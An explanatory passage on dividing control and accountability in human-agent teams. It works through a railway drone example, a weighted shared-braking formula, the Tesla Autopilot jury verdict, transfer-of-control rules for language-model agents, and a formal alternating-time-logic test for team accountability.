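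People's ratings of how responsible they feel can help predict whether they will act, since someone who does not feel responsible for a machine's decisions is unlikely to check them. But a feeling of control is poor evidence that a person could have changed the outcome. To find that out, an investigator needs to know when the information arrived, how long the person had to act, and whether the system would have accepted an override.

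### A supervisor who takes the blame

All these designs leave a human formally in charge in some way. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers.

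The 2020 patterns are open to this objection. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* says that one advantage of leaving moral decisions to a human is that the human is responsible for all of them, including those the human misses. It also warns that the human may become an "ethical scapegoat" if someone applies the pattern wrongly, but does not explain what that would involve. The experiments suggest that ordinary use could also make the human a scapegoat. A participant in the firefighting study who let the robot keep a sensitive decision had a button to take it back, and an unsympathetic inquiry might blame the participant for not pressing it.

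Verhagen and colleagues recommend involving people in more decisions and explaining the consequences. Their results give this some support, but involvement takes effort. Participants' sense of control was the weakest of the five results about twice as often with the less autonomous robot as with the more autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues attribute this to the heavier demands that the less autonomous robot placed on participants.

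Van der Waa and colleagues want agents to monitor people's workload and adapt how they collaborate and explain. This would address the right problem if it worked. They also suggest that agents could motivate people under time pressure to stay involved by reminding them that others can hold them responsible. This suggestion is much weaker, because a reminder does not give an overloaded supervisor more time.

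Van den Bosch and colleagues argue that control has to come from every level of an organisation, including the people who commission, design and develop a system. This is the best of the replies, because those people decide how many drones one operator supervises and how long a countdown lasts. The four patterns show only operators and machines, but the pattern language can also represent designers, developers and clients as agents, and a pattern for a real team should include them.

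The definition of accountability used here also gives the supervisor some protection, because an agent must have been able to deliver the task to be accountable for it. An operator assigned to supervise 40 drones with one second for each decision is not able to do so, and the investigator should turn to whoever made that allocation. The supervisor loses this protection if the investigator assumes that anyone who has a button is able to use it.

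### A pattern for the railway

The railway controller has other lines to look after, while the drone can watch one continuously. The best starting point is therefore the pattern in which the machine raises the alarm, with a countdown like the one for the naval boats:

1. The drone watches the line and sends a "line clear" signal every few seconds. If a signal is missing, the controller checks the line in some other way.
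2. When the drone detects an obstruction, it reports to the controller and the planning agent, with a picture and the distance to the train.
3. The planning agent proposes a stop and starts a visible 20-second countdown. The controller can order the stop at once or cancel it.
4. If the controller does neither, the planning agent orders the stop.

The train stops by default if the controller is silent, which is sensible because a needless stop usually causes only a delay, while failing to stop when necessary can kill. The same rule would be far more dangerous for a naval boat about to escalate a confrontation. The drone does not need a model of moral values if it reports every obstruction and lets the controller judge which ones matter.

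In failure B this arrangement would probably have stopped the train. In failure A the train would still have lacked the drone's report, but if the drone had stopped working altogether, the controller could have inferred from the missing signal that nobody was watching the line. The arrangement would fail if the drone overlooked a tree and so kept sending "line clear".

The duty manager would have to give the planning agent its new task, since the controller may not pass on the order to stop. The manager should also state whether a controller may deliberately let the countdown run out or has a duty to respond. Otherwise an investigator could not tell a controller who relied on the agreed backup from one who was asleep.

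A different pattern would suit other conditions. If the drone often mistook shadows for trees, the controller should watch the camera feed and decide alone, but only if they supervised a single line and had regular breaks. For a slower decision, such as whether to send a repair crew onto the track in a storm, the controller would already be following events and have time to read an explanation of the risks.

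If the train were only ten seconds from the obstruction, or the controller's connection had failed, a countdown would be useless. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that people can still keep some control then by deciding in advance when and how a machine may act. The duty manager could instruct the planning agent to order an immediate stop whenever the drone reports something larger than a dog. An agent need not be a full moral agent to follow such a narrow rule, but the manager would have to answer for the size threshold.

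## Representing control that a human and an agent share

With a countdown, anyone who knows when the order was due also knows whose decision it was at that moment. Control alternates between the human and the agent, which engineers often call traded control. Shared control is harder to describe because both influence the same action at once, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system turn the steering wheel together.

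*Shared control is the sharp end of cooperation* (Flemisch et al., 2016) describes shared control as cooperation at the level of control. People and machines can also cooperate at higher levels. For example, the controller and the planning agent would be cooperating if they agreed which of two trains to stop first, but they would share control only if both then worked the same brake.

Other researchers use the term differently. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) reports little consensus on what shared control is or how to design or evaluate it, and proposes a definition and a set of axioms to connect different fields. An investigator who finds "shared control" in a manual should therefore check which inputs reached the brake and how the system combined them.

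A team can also share one part of a task and divide the rest. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that many classifications rank a system on a single scale of machine authority, in one case with ten levels. But authority can differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. On the railway, for example, the drone could gather information alone while the controller and the planning agent both brake, and a single level for the whole team would not show this difference.

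### Two inputs to one brake

Suppose the railway company replaces the order to stop with graded braking. After the drone reports an obstruction, the controller and the planning agent each send a braking level between 0 (none) and 1 (full). The duty manager has given them the joint task of stopping the train. Software combines their inputs into one command:

u = αh + (1 − α)a

Here h is the human's input, a is the agent's input, and α is the weight of the human's input. The human alone is in control when α is 1, and the agent alone is in control when α is 0. If α only switches between these two values, the human and the agent alternate control. They share control when α is between 0 and 1.

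On the night of the accident, α is 0.75, the controller sends 0.2, and the planning agent sends 0.9. The train needs a command of at least 0.5 to stop in time.

u = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375

The train does not stop. The table shows what each party would have had to change, with everything else as it was.

| Who could have acted differently | What would have stopped the train | Was it possible? |
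|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | a of at least 1.4 | No. Even full braking gives only u = 0.40 |
| Controller | h of at least about 0.37 | Yes |
| Whoever set α | α of at most about 0.57 | Yes, but only before the event |

The planning agent braked much harder than the controller but could not have prevented the collision. Under this setting, it can never stop a train alone, because its input contributes at most 0.25. The controller can stop the train by sending 0.67 or more, whatever the agent does. If accountability requires the ability to carry out the task, the controller is accountable.

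This result depends on which actions the model includes. In the formula, the planning agent can only choose a braking level. If the agent could also have sounded an alarm at the controller's desk, it might have prevented the collision that way, and the investigator would need to add the alarm to the model before clearing the agent.

### Whoever set the weight

With an α of 0.57 or less, the same two inputs would have stopped the train. However, a high α lets the controller prevent a needless stop by not braking. If the agent brakes fully for a shadow and the controller sends 0, the command is 1 − α, which is below the level needed to stop for any α above 0.5.

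But 0.75 is higher than that reason requires. At 0.55 the controller could still prevent a needless stop and stop the train alone. The command on the night would have been 0.515, which is just enough. Whoever chose 0.75 should be able to explain what the extra weight was for.

Condemning the choice only because 0.55 happened to work that night would be unfair, since a weight of 0.55 would also have failed if the controller had sent 0.1. Averaging the inputs is the larger mistake. With any α above 0.5, a train whose controller has fallen asleep will not stop, however hard the planning agent brakes. Using the larger of the two inputs would have given a command of 0.9, but the controller would then need a separate way to cancel a false alarm.

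The task of the person who set α, if anyone gave them one, was to choose a setting that would let the controller and the planning agent stop trains reliably, not to stop this particular train. An organisation model that includes only the people and machines on duty leaves out that task, so an investigator who follows the model will look no further than the controller.

### When the controller cannot see the agent's input

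How hard the controller has to brake depends on the agent's input, which the controller may not know.

| What the controller knows | Smallest input certain to be enough |
|---|---|
| α, and that the agent is sending 0.9 | About 0.37 |
| α, but not the agent's input | About 0.67 |
| Neither | None. If α were 0.4 and the agent sent nothing, even full braking would give only 0.4 |

A controller who knows α but cannot see the agent's input can still choose safely by braking at 0.67 or more. As with the two driverless vehicles at the crossing, missing information is no excuse when a safe choice exists, provided the controller knows about the obstruction and understands the formula.

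The controller has a better excuse if they did not know the weight α. Someone who feels the train slowing might assume that the agent is handling it and brake only lightly. Full braking would still be the best way to prevent a collision, but it can throw standing passengers to the floor, so a controller who expected the agent to do most of the braking had a reason not to brake fully. Whoever left α out of the training and off the display would then be more accountable.

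Coactive design, the method by Johnson and colleagues, is meant to prevent this kind of confusion. It starts from the ways in which team members depend on one another and aims for three properties:

- Observability: others can see the relevant parts of an agent's state and what it knows about the task.
- Predictability: others can foresee its actions well enough to rely on them in planning their own.
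- Directability: others can influence what it does, and it can influence them.

For the brake, observability would require a display that shows the agent's input beside the controller's own. For predictability, the controller would need to know α, and the agent would need to brake in much the same way for similar obstructions. A lever that changes α, or an emergency brake that bypasses the formula, could provide directability. The existing design lets the controller direct the train but not the planning agent.

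Coactive design also compares what each team member can do alone with what it can do for others. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a performer scores 3 if it can carry out a function without help, 2 if it can but not reliably, 1 if it needs support and 0 if it cannot do it. Supporters are scored on a similar scale, from making the work more efficient down to being no help. For stopping the train, the controller would score 3 as a performer and the planning agent would score 1.

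Baber and colleagues add up the scores for each team member, but the total doesn't show the score for the function that failed, which an investigator needs. In their simulated maze, an agent that collects tokens and a "neutral" agent that frees trapped teammates both total 9 as performers, although the neutral agent cannot collect tokens.

They also argue that when a person relies too much on automation, becomes less attentive and the mission fails, the whole team has failed and shares accountability. That may be a fair description of the controller and the planning agent, but it leaves a responsibility void if nobody then works out each one's share.

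### When an agent should transfer control

The human and the machine take turns leading in what Jennings and colleagues call flexible autonomy, so α would change over time. An investigator would then need to know its value at each moment and who or what changed it.

If the planning agent can change α itself, it needs a rule for when to do so. Researchers have studied such rules for decades under the name "adjustable autonomy". According to Mirsky and colleagues, transfer-of-control strategies take into account how good each party's decision would be, how long a transfer takes and how burdensome the coordination is.

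Some invented figures show how such a rule could work. Suppose the planning agent decides correctly whether to stop in 85% of cases and the controller in 95%. The agent can act now or ask the controller. If the controller does not answer in time, the agent acts late and succeeds only half as often as it would have done, in 42.5% of cases. If p is the chance of an answer in time, the success rate from asking is:

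0.95p + 0.425(1 − p)

This is higher than 85% only if p is above about 0.81. So the agent should keep the decision when the controller is likely to be busy, even though the controller has better judgement. A log of these estimates would help an investigator tell a badly chosen rule from a good rule that was given wrong figures.

Mirsky and colleagues propose applying this older work to agents built on language models. Their example is a personal assistant with access to someone's calendar and email. It might reschedule a routine appointment without asking, but not cancel an important meeting. Such an agent has to choose among acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and handing over control, and an action may already be under way by the time the person replies.

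Their proposals go beyond the calculation above in several ways:

- The rule should consider whether the agent can undo an action, what it has permission to do, whether a person is available, and how uncertain it is what a software tool will do.
- Users should be able to set limits in advance on resources, tools and the scope of a task, without having to specify every action.
- The software that coordinates the agents should keep track of responsibilities and unfinished commitments, so that a failure leads to renewed coordination and not just to another attempt by a model.
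- An agent may learn which behaviour earns it more autonomy, but it should still respect the limits the user chose.

They also warn that too many requests for approval overburden a person, and that asking is useless if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to answer. A system can therefore follow its transfer rule exactly and still hand a decision to someone who cannot make it. An investigator should not assume that the human became accountable at the moment of transfer.

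Rules from older systems may not work as well for language models. Mirsky and colleagues note that guarantees can fail when an agent misinterprets language, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. The 85% figure in the example would also be doubtful, because an agent's stated confidence may be weak evidence of how well it can tell its correct judgements from its wrong ones.

### Tracking and tracing

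More weight for the human does not necessarily mean better human control. If α had been 1, the controller would have had complete control of the brake, and the command would have been only 0.2. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control avoids measuring control by the size of the human's input. It has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
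- Tracing: someone can trace the system's behaviour back to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what the system can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them morally responsible for its effects.

Whether the braking system meets the tracking condition depends on why the controller sent 0.2. If the object was a plastic bag, and the controller had seen this and wanted the train only to slow down, a command of 0.375 fits the controller's reasons fairly well, although the agent made the train brake harder than the controller wanted. If the object was a fallen tree and the controller was distracted, tracking fails. Everyone involved had reason to want the train to stop, and the agent's input reflected that reason, but the formula reduced its effect to a quarter. The values of h, a and α are the same in both cases, so a log of them would not show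 the difference.

The controller is the obvious candidate for tracing, but only if they knew how the system combined the inputs. The engineer who set α might understand the formula but not how much braking a train needs, while the controller might understand trains but have never heard of α. Tracing then fails unless someone else, such as the manager who approved the system, understands both. Without such a person, there would be a responsibility gap even though the team members are competent and together know enough.

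The remedy is to make sure, before the system goes into service, that a particular person understands it and accepts responsibility for it. But because tracing needs only one such person, a company might meet this requirement on paper by having the controller sign a form, without giving the controller a view of the agent's input or time to respond to it.

### The Florida verdict on Tesla's Autopilot

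In August 2025, a jury in Miami had to divide fault for a crash that happened while a driver and an automated system shared control of a car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and regulate speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

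Before the trial, the court set out what the parties agreed and disputed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The driver and the machine had controlled different parts of the same movement:

| Part of the driving | What happened |
|---|---|
| Speed | McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, overriding the cruise control's limit of 45 mph |
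| Steering | Autopilot continued to steer |
| Watching the road | This was McGee's job, and he was looking down. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but did not warn him of them |
| Braking | Neither braked before the impact. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brake |

A single α could not describe this, because the driver had most or all of the control over speed and much less over steering. The model would need a separate weight for each.

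About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. Autopilot then aborted with a visual alert roughly 1.65 seconds before the impact. At 62 mph, the car covers about 46 metres in that time. The driver was looking for his phone on the floor, so this was useless as a transfer of control.

The evidence against McGee was strong. He accepted that driving safely was his responsibility even with Autopilot on, that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from accelerating.

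There was also evidence that his inattention was foreseeable. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. The owner's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed it on a two-lane county road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, later found a mismatch between Autopilot's "weak usage controls and high control authority".

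The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reported that the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's third of the compensatory damages came to about $42.6 million, so with the punitive damages it owed about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay his share.

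The jury published no calculation for the percentages, and its reasons can only be inferred. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) lists the plaintiffs' three main complaints about the design: Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for, it monitored drivers only through their hands on the wheel, and the emergency brake responded only to objects in the car's lane. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that the jury probably accepted the criticisms about roads and driver monitoring.

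All three complaints concern decisions that Tesla made before the journey, much like the choice of α. One of the plaintiffs' experts had agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Someone who looked only at those seconds would have had little reason to assign Tesla a third of the fault.

The facts also show how a driver can have a formal duty even when the conditions of tracking and tracing are not met. The car did not respond to hazards it had detected, which counts against tracking. As for tracing, McGee understood that he was in charge, but he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. If that is true, he did not understand what the system could do, and an investigator would have to look for someone at Tesla who did.

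The verdict has limited use as a precedent for other teams. It concerned legal liability for a defective product and inadequate warnings, not whether someone had failed at an allocated task. The same percentages would also have had a different effect if the driver had been the one injured. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver who was 67% at fault would then receive no damages in most American states.

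Tesla asked the trial court to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that liability would discourage manufacturers from introducing safety features. It also argued that Florida law limited punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). She held that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

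The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla again blames the driver's recklessness for the crash and denies that a defect caused it. In *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), the plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety.

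## Deciding whether a team is accountable for a failed task

The jury in Miami decided in a single verdict who was at fault and in what proportion. An investigator on the railway can separate these questions and first ask whether any team is accountable. In *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, Yazdanpanah and colleagues turn their definition of accountability into a test that a computer can run. The hard part is deciding whether the team could have carried out its task, because that depends on what everyone outside the team does.

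### The railway as a game

The test needs a concurrent game structure, which is a map of everything that can happen in a system. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, developed such maps for systems whose behaviour depends partly on their surroundings. A map contains:

- a set of agents, Σ, and a set of states, Q
- a set of propositions, Π, such as "the train has stopped", and a function π that gives the states in which each proposition is true
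- a set of actions, Act, and a function d that gives the actions open to each agent in each state
- a transition function, o, that gives the next state for every joint move, meaning one action from each agent at the same time.

Five states are enough for the railway. An agent that the table does not mention can only wait.

| State | Situation | Joint move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | There is an obstruction on the line | The drone reports | q1 |
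| q0 | | The drone stays silent | q2 |
| q1 | The drone has reported | The controller, the planning agent or both order a stop | q3 |
| q1 | | Neither orders a stop | q4 |
| q2 | The drone has missed its chance to report | Any orders or none | q4 |
| q3 | The train has stopped | All wait | q3 |
| q4 | The train has not stopped in time | All wait | q4 |

A history is the path the system took. Failure A is the history q0, q2, q4, and failure B is q0, q1, q4.

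### What a coalition can ensure

A strategy gives an agent an action for every state. A coalition's strategy consists of one such plan for each member. Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL) has an operator for what a coalition can achieve in this way:

⟪Γ⟫◇φ

The formula means that coalition Γ has a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the other agents do. With ◯ in place of ◇, φ must be true in the next state, and with □, φ must always be true. Alur and colleagues explain the operator as a game between one player, who chooses all the coalition's actions, and an opponent, who chooses everyone else's. The formula is true if the coalition's player can win whatever the opponent does.

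This condition is stricter than possibility. In q0 the train can still stop if everyone helps, but the controller cannot ensure that it does, because the drone may stay silent.

| Coalition | Can ensure a stop from q0? | From q1? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | No | No |
| Controller | No | Yes |
| Planning agent | No | Yes |
| Drone and controller | Yes | Yes |
| Drone and planning agent | Yes | Yes |
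| Controller and planning agent | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes |

No coalition can stop the train from q2.

### The definition

Yazdanpanah and colleagues don't specify a method for allocating tasks. They record only the resulting allocation, using two functions. Tᵃ(Γ, φ, q) is 1 if team Γ received the task of bringing about φ in state q. Tᵈ(Γ, φ, q) is 1 if the team was due to deliver φ by state q. A single agent counts as a team of one.

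Suppose that the history h ends in state q. Team Γ is *weakly accountable* for φ if:

1. φ is false in q,
2. Tᵈ(Γ, φ, q) = 1, and
3. Γ received the task in some state of h and, in that state or a later one in h, had a strategy to ensure φ in time.

A team is *accountable* if it is weakly accountable and no smaller team inside it is. For a project, which is a set of tasks, the team must meet the definition for every task.

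The paper words the third condition slightly differently, requiring a strategy to ensure that φ holds in q itself. Read literally, this condition is impossible to meet, because the first condition states that φ is false in q. The reading given here, that the team could have steered the system to a different state, fits the paper's examples and algorithm.

### Verdicts on the railway

The duty manager gave the task to the drone and the controller together. In both failures the train did not stop, although from q0 they could together have ensured that it did. Neither was given the task alone, so there is no smaller team to consider, and they are accountable as a team.

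The verdict is the same for both failures, although the drone did its part in failure B. The definition compares what the team delivered with what it could have delivered, regardless of which member failed. The investigator therefore still has to divide the accountability between the members.

Other allocations would have led to other verdicts:

| Team with the task | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
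| Drone and controller | Accountable | Accountable |
| Drone and planning agent | Accountable | Accountable |
| Controller and planning agent | Not accountable | Accountable |

The controller and the planning agent cannot stop the train without the drone. In failure A the drone never reported, so they were never able to do the task. In failure B they became able to do it in q1, which meets the third condition because the ability can arise after the allocation. Yazdanpanah and colleagues call an allocation suitable if every team can do its task when it receives the task. This allocation would have been unsuitable, and the duty manager would have to explain it after failure A.

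In the actual allocation, the planning agent had no task, so it can be responsible only in the strategic sense, which does not involve tasks. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defines a group as responsible in this sense if it could have avoided the outcome at some point in the history and no smaller group could have. If everyone knew the situation, the planning agent and the controller are each responsible alone for failure B. The planning agent and the drone are responsible together for failure A.

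Accountability also depends on when a task is allocated. In the 2021 paper's example, a vaccination project needs six units of vaccine. One team has the task of delivering them, and a team of injectors is to receive its task once the vaccine arrives. If nothing arrives, the delivery team is accountable for the missing vaccine, but nobody is accountable for the missing injections, because the injectors never received their task. If all six agents had been given both tasks at the start, the whole group would have been weakly accountable for both. A duty manager who wants someone to be accountable for every missed order should therefore allocate the order before the drone reports.

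### When a team has more members than it needs

Suppose the manager had given the task to all three agents as one team. Two would have been enough, but the definition compares the team only with smaller teams that also held the task, and no smaller team did. So all three are accountable, including an agent the others did not need.

The paper's discussion suggests that its definition should do more than this. It describes an accountable team as having no excess members. That would be true here only if giving a task to a team also counted as giving it to every smaller team able to do it. There would then be two accountable teams, the drone with the controller and the drone with the planning agent. The manager should state which of these they mean by the allocation, because each agent's share may depend on it.

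The paper's corollary that any team containing an accountable team is weakly accountable has a similar slip, because it holds only if the larger team also had the task. Otherwise, adding the planning agent to an accountable team would be enough to make it a member of a weakly accountable team.

### Moving the planning agent out of the watch group

The game above contains no messages, and a report in q1 is assumed to reach both the controller and the planning agent. In the Agent/Group/Role model, agents can exchange messages only if they share a group, and a designer has to translate this rule into the actions the game allows.

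Suppose the planning agent's software lets it order a stop only after it receives a report, and the company moves the agent from the watch group to a separate timetabling group. The drone and the controller can then no longer send it anything, so the designer removes "order a stop" from the agent's actions in q1.

| Coalition | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent, from q1 | Able | Unable |
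| Drone and planning agent, from q0 | Able | Unable |
| Drone and controller, from q0 | Able | Able |
| Controller and planning agent, from q1 | Able | Able, but only because of the controller |

The drone and the controller are as accountable as before. But the planning agent is no longer responsible for either failure, even in the sense that does not require having a task, and the railway has lost its backup. If the manager had given the task to the drone and the planning agent, neither would be accountable after the move. The investigator would then ask who changed the groups without reallocating the task.

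Placing the planning agent in the management group would not restore this pair's ability, because the drone and the planning agent would depend on the controller, which belongs to that group, to forward the report.

### Running the check

The algorithm in the 2021 paper works as follows:

1. Check whether φ is false in the final state. If it is true, nobody is accountable.
2. List the teams that were due to deliver φ by then.
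3. For each team, go back through the history one state at a time and check whether the team could have ensured φ from there.
4. If it could have done so from any of these states, add it to the list of weakly accountable teams.

To find the states from which a coalition can succeed, the computer starts with those in which φ is already true. It then repeatedly adds any state from which the coalition can force the system into the set in one step. For the drone and the controller, it starts with q3, adds q1, where the controller can order a stop, and then adds q0, where the drone can report. It never adds q2 or q4.

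The algorithm does not check that the team was able to do the task after receiving it, which the definition requires. Suppose the manager had given the drone and the controller their task only in q2, when it was too late to stop the train. Under the definition they would not be accountable, but the algorithm would still list them because they could have stopped the train from q0, before they had the task. The algorithm also returns weakly accountable teams, so someone has to remove any team that contains a smaller team on the list.

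Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove several properties of the definition. If only one team had the task, no more than one team can be accountable. If k teams had the task, the allocation was suitable and one of the teams is accountable, then the other k − 1 are at least weakly accountable. A backup team therefore has to account for a failure too, even if the main team should have acted first. Whenever a team is weakly accountable for a project, each task in the project has an accountable team.

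They also prove that the question is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always ends with the right answer, and that the check takes time proportional to

l × DR(φ) × |M| × |φ|

Here l is the length of the history, DR(φ) is the number of teams with the task, |M| is the number of transitions in the game, and |φ| is the length of the formula. The railway has 12 transitions, one team and two earlier states to check, so an investigator can do the calculation by hand.

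### What the investigator has to assume

These judgements require a correct map of the system and a known history. In their 2019 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume a judge who knows everything, and suggest two other kinds for future work. A cautious judge holds a group responsible only if it is responsible in every history that fits the evidence, while a credulous judge needs only one such history. If the drone's log is missing, the investigator may not know whether failure A or failure B took place. The drone and the controller are accountable in both, so even a cautious investigator can hold them accountable. If the controller and the planning agent had held the task instead, only a credulous investigator would hold them accountable.

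The model also fixes each agent's abilities. The function d gives a tired controller the same actions as a rested one, unless the designer adds separate states for tiredness. The operator holds only if the coalition is certain to succeed. If the map includes a radio that occasionally loses a report, the drone and the controller can no longer ensure a stop from q0. They would then not be accountable for failure A, even if the radio was working and the drone never tried to report. Probabilistic versions of the logic avoid this by representing how likely a coalition is to succeed.

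Yazdanpanah and colleagues also assume that team members can coordinate. They count a coalition as able to do a task if some joint plan would work, whether or not its members have agreed on it. The two driverless vehicles at the crossing, for example, count as able, but may fail simply because each is waiting for the other to go first.

### A winning strategy that nobody knows about

Perfect information means agents always know which state the system is in. Without it, agents can use only uniform strategies, in which an agent does the same thing in any two states it cannot tell apart.

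*Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* (Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, 2010) illustrates the difference with two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a ring with positions 0, 1 and 2. If both push or both wait, the carriage does not move. If only one pushes, the carriage moves in the direction that robot pushes. Starting from position 0, robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2. If robot 1 cannot tell these two positions apart, it cannot follow that plan.

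The robots could still succeed if both waited. But robot 2 cannot tell position 0 from position 1, so as far as it knows, the carriage may already be where it should not be. The pair has a winning strategy without knowing that it has one. Bulling and colleagues do not count this as an ability, because their definition requires a strategy to work from every state that any member of the coalition considers possible.

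The formal definition in the 2019 paper by Yazdanpanah and colleagues is less strict. It requires a uniform strategy, but the strategy only has to work from the state the system was actually in. This can change the verdict on a controller. Suppose the task is to stop trains when the line is obstructed and let them run otherwise. Suppose also that in failure B the report never appeared on the screen, and that the screen looks equally blank when the line is clear.

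| Definition | Was the controller able in q1? |
|---|---|
| Perfect information | Yes. Order a stop if there is an obstruction, and otherwise wait |
| Uniform strategy, judged from the actual state | Yes. "Order a stop whenever the screen is blank" would have worked that night |
| Uniform strategy, judged from every state the controller considered possible | No. The same plan would stop trains on a clear line |

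The last definition suits accountability best, because the controller had no reason to stop that train. *Collective Responsibility in Multiagent Settings* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) requires a uniform strategy for accountability and describes it as one that is effective under the group's imperfect information, which suggests this stricter reading. The perfect-information test also dates from 2021, so an investigator who cites "the 2021 definition" should say which one.

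Some verdicts would be the same even if the team had known more. In the 2019 paper's main example, four leaders visit a king. N can put 1 gram of poison into his wine and E can put in 3 grams. Afterwards, W can add 3 grams of an antidote and S can add 5 grams. Each gram of antidote neutralises a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either left over will kill him. All four add their doses and the king dies. N and W are not jointly responsible, which the paper attributes to their lack of knowledge. But if E holds back, S can kill the king whatever N and W do, since N's gram of poison still leaves at least 4 grams of antidote. N and W could not prevent this even if they knew exactly what was in the wine. Before excusing a team for what it did not know, an investigator should check whether knowing would have helped.

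### The cost of checking

Imperfect information also makes the check harder. The computer has to consider whole strategies rather than build one backwards state by state, because choosing an action in one state fixes the action in every state that looks the same to the agent. In the 2019 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues show that checking responsibility takes at most 1 + k(1 + |Γ|) ability checks for a history with k steps and |Γ| agents. For two agents and two steps that is only seven checks, but each may take a lot of computation.

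Researchers classify such problems by how the effort grows in the worst case. For problems in P, the time grows as a polynomial of the input size. Δ₂ᴾ and Δ₃ᴾ are believed to be harder classes, PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME allows exponential time. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. The results for ATL, as Bulling and colleagues summarise them, depend on how one measures the size of the system:

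| Agents | Size in transitions | Size in states and agents | Compact description of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | P-complete | Δ₃ᴾ-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Imperfect information, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Δ₃ᴾ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Imperfect information, full memory | Believed undecidable | Believed undecidable | Believed undecidable |

Jamroga and Dix (2006) proved the Δ₂ᴾ result in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*, after previously stating otherwise. For agents with full memory, Alur and colleagues had already reported that the problem is generally undecidable, but Bulling and colleagues knew of no formal proof. Memory can give agents new abilities. For example, robots that remember their moves can work out where the carriage is after three steps and then take it anywhere.

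For compact descriptions, imperfect information is the easier case, because agents that see less have fewer strategies to check.

The test by Yazdanpanah and colleagues belongs in the top left cell, where the time is proportional to the number of transitions. That number can be very large, since 20 agents with two possible actions each have more than a million joint moves from a single state. The Δ₃ᴾ result for perfect information in *Model Checking Abilities of Agents* accounts for this growth because it measures size in states and agents.

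An investigator can keep the game small by including only agents and actions that could have affected the failed task, but may leave out the one that mattered. The investigator can also settle for an approximate answer, as Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues propose in *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*. A lower approximation can confirm that the team could have done the task, and an upper approximation can rule this out. If neither does, the team's ability remains unknown, and the investigator should not record the team as either accountable or cleared.

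## Dividing accountability among the members of a team

The drone and the controller are accountable together, but this leaves a responsibility void because it does not determine how accountable each one is. The poisoned canteen puzzle shows why dividing accountability is difficult. One enemy poisons the water in a traveller's canteen, another empties the canteen, and the traveller dies. Under the "but for" test, an enemy is responsible only if the traveller would have survived without that enemy's act. Neither is responsible by this test, because without the poison the traveller would still have had no water, and if the canteen had stayed full, he would have drunk the poison.

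The test fails here because it changes one act at a time. If both enemies had held back, the traveller would have had clean water, so the two acts together do pass the test. Baier and colleagues use this idea to define causal backward responsibility. A group has it if the group could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept to their strategies, and no smaller group could have. They prove that this definition matches but-for causation in the causal models of Halpern and Pearl. In the canteen case, the two enemies form the responsible group, and each gets half the responsibility because their positions are the same.

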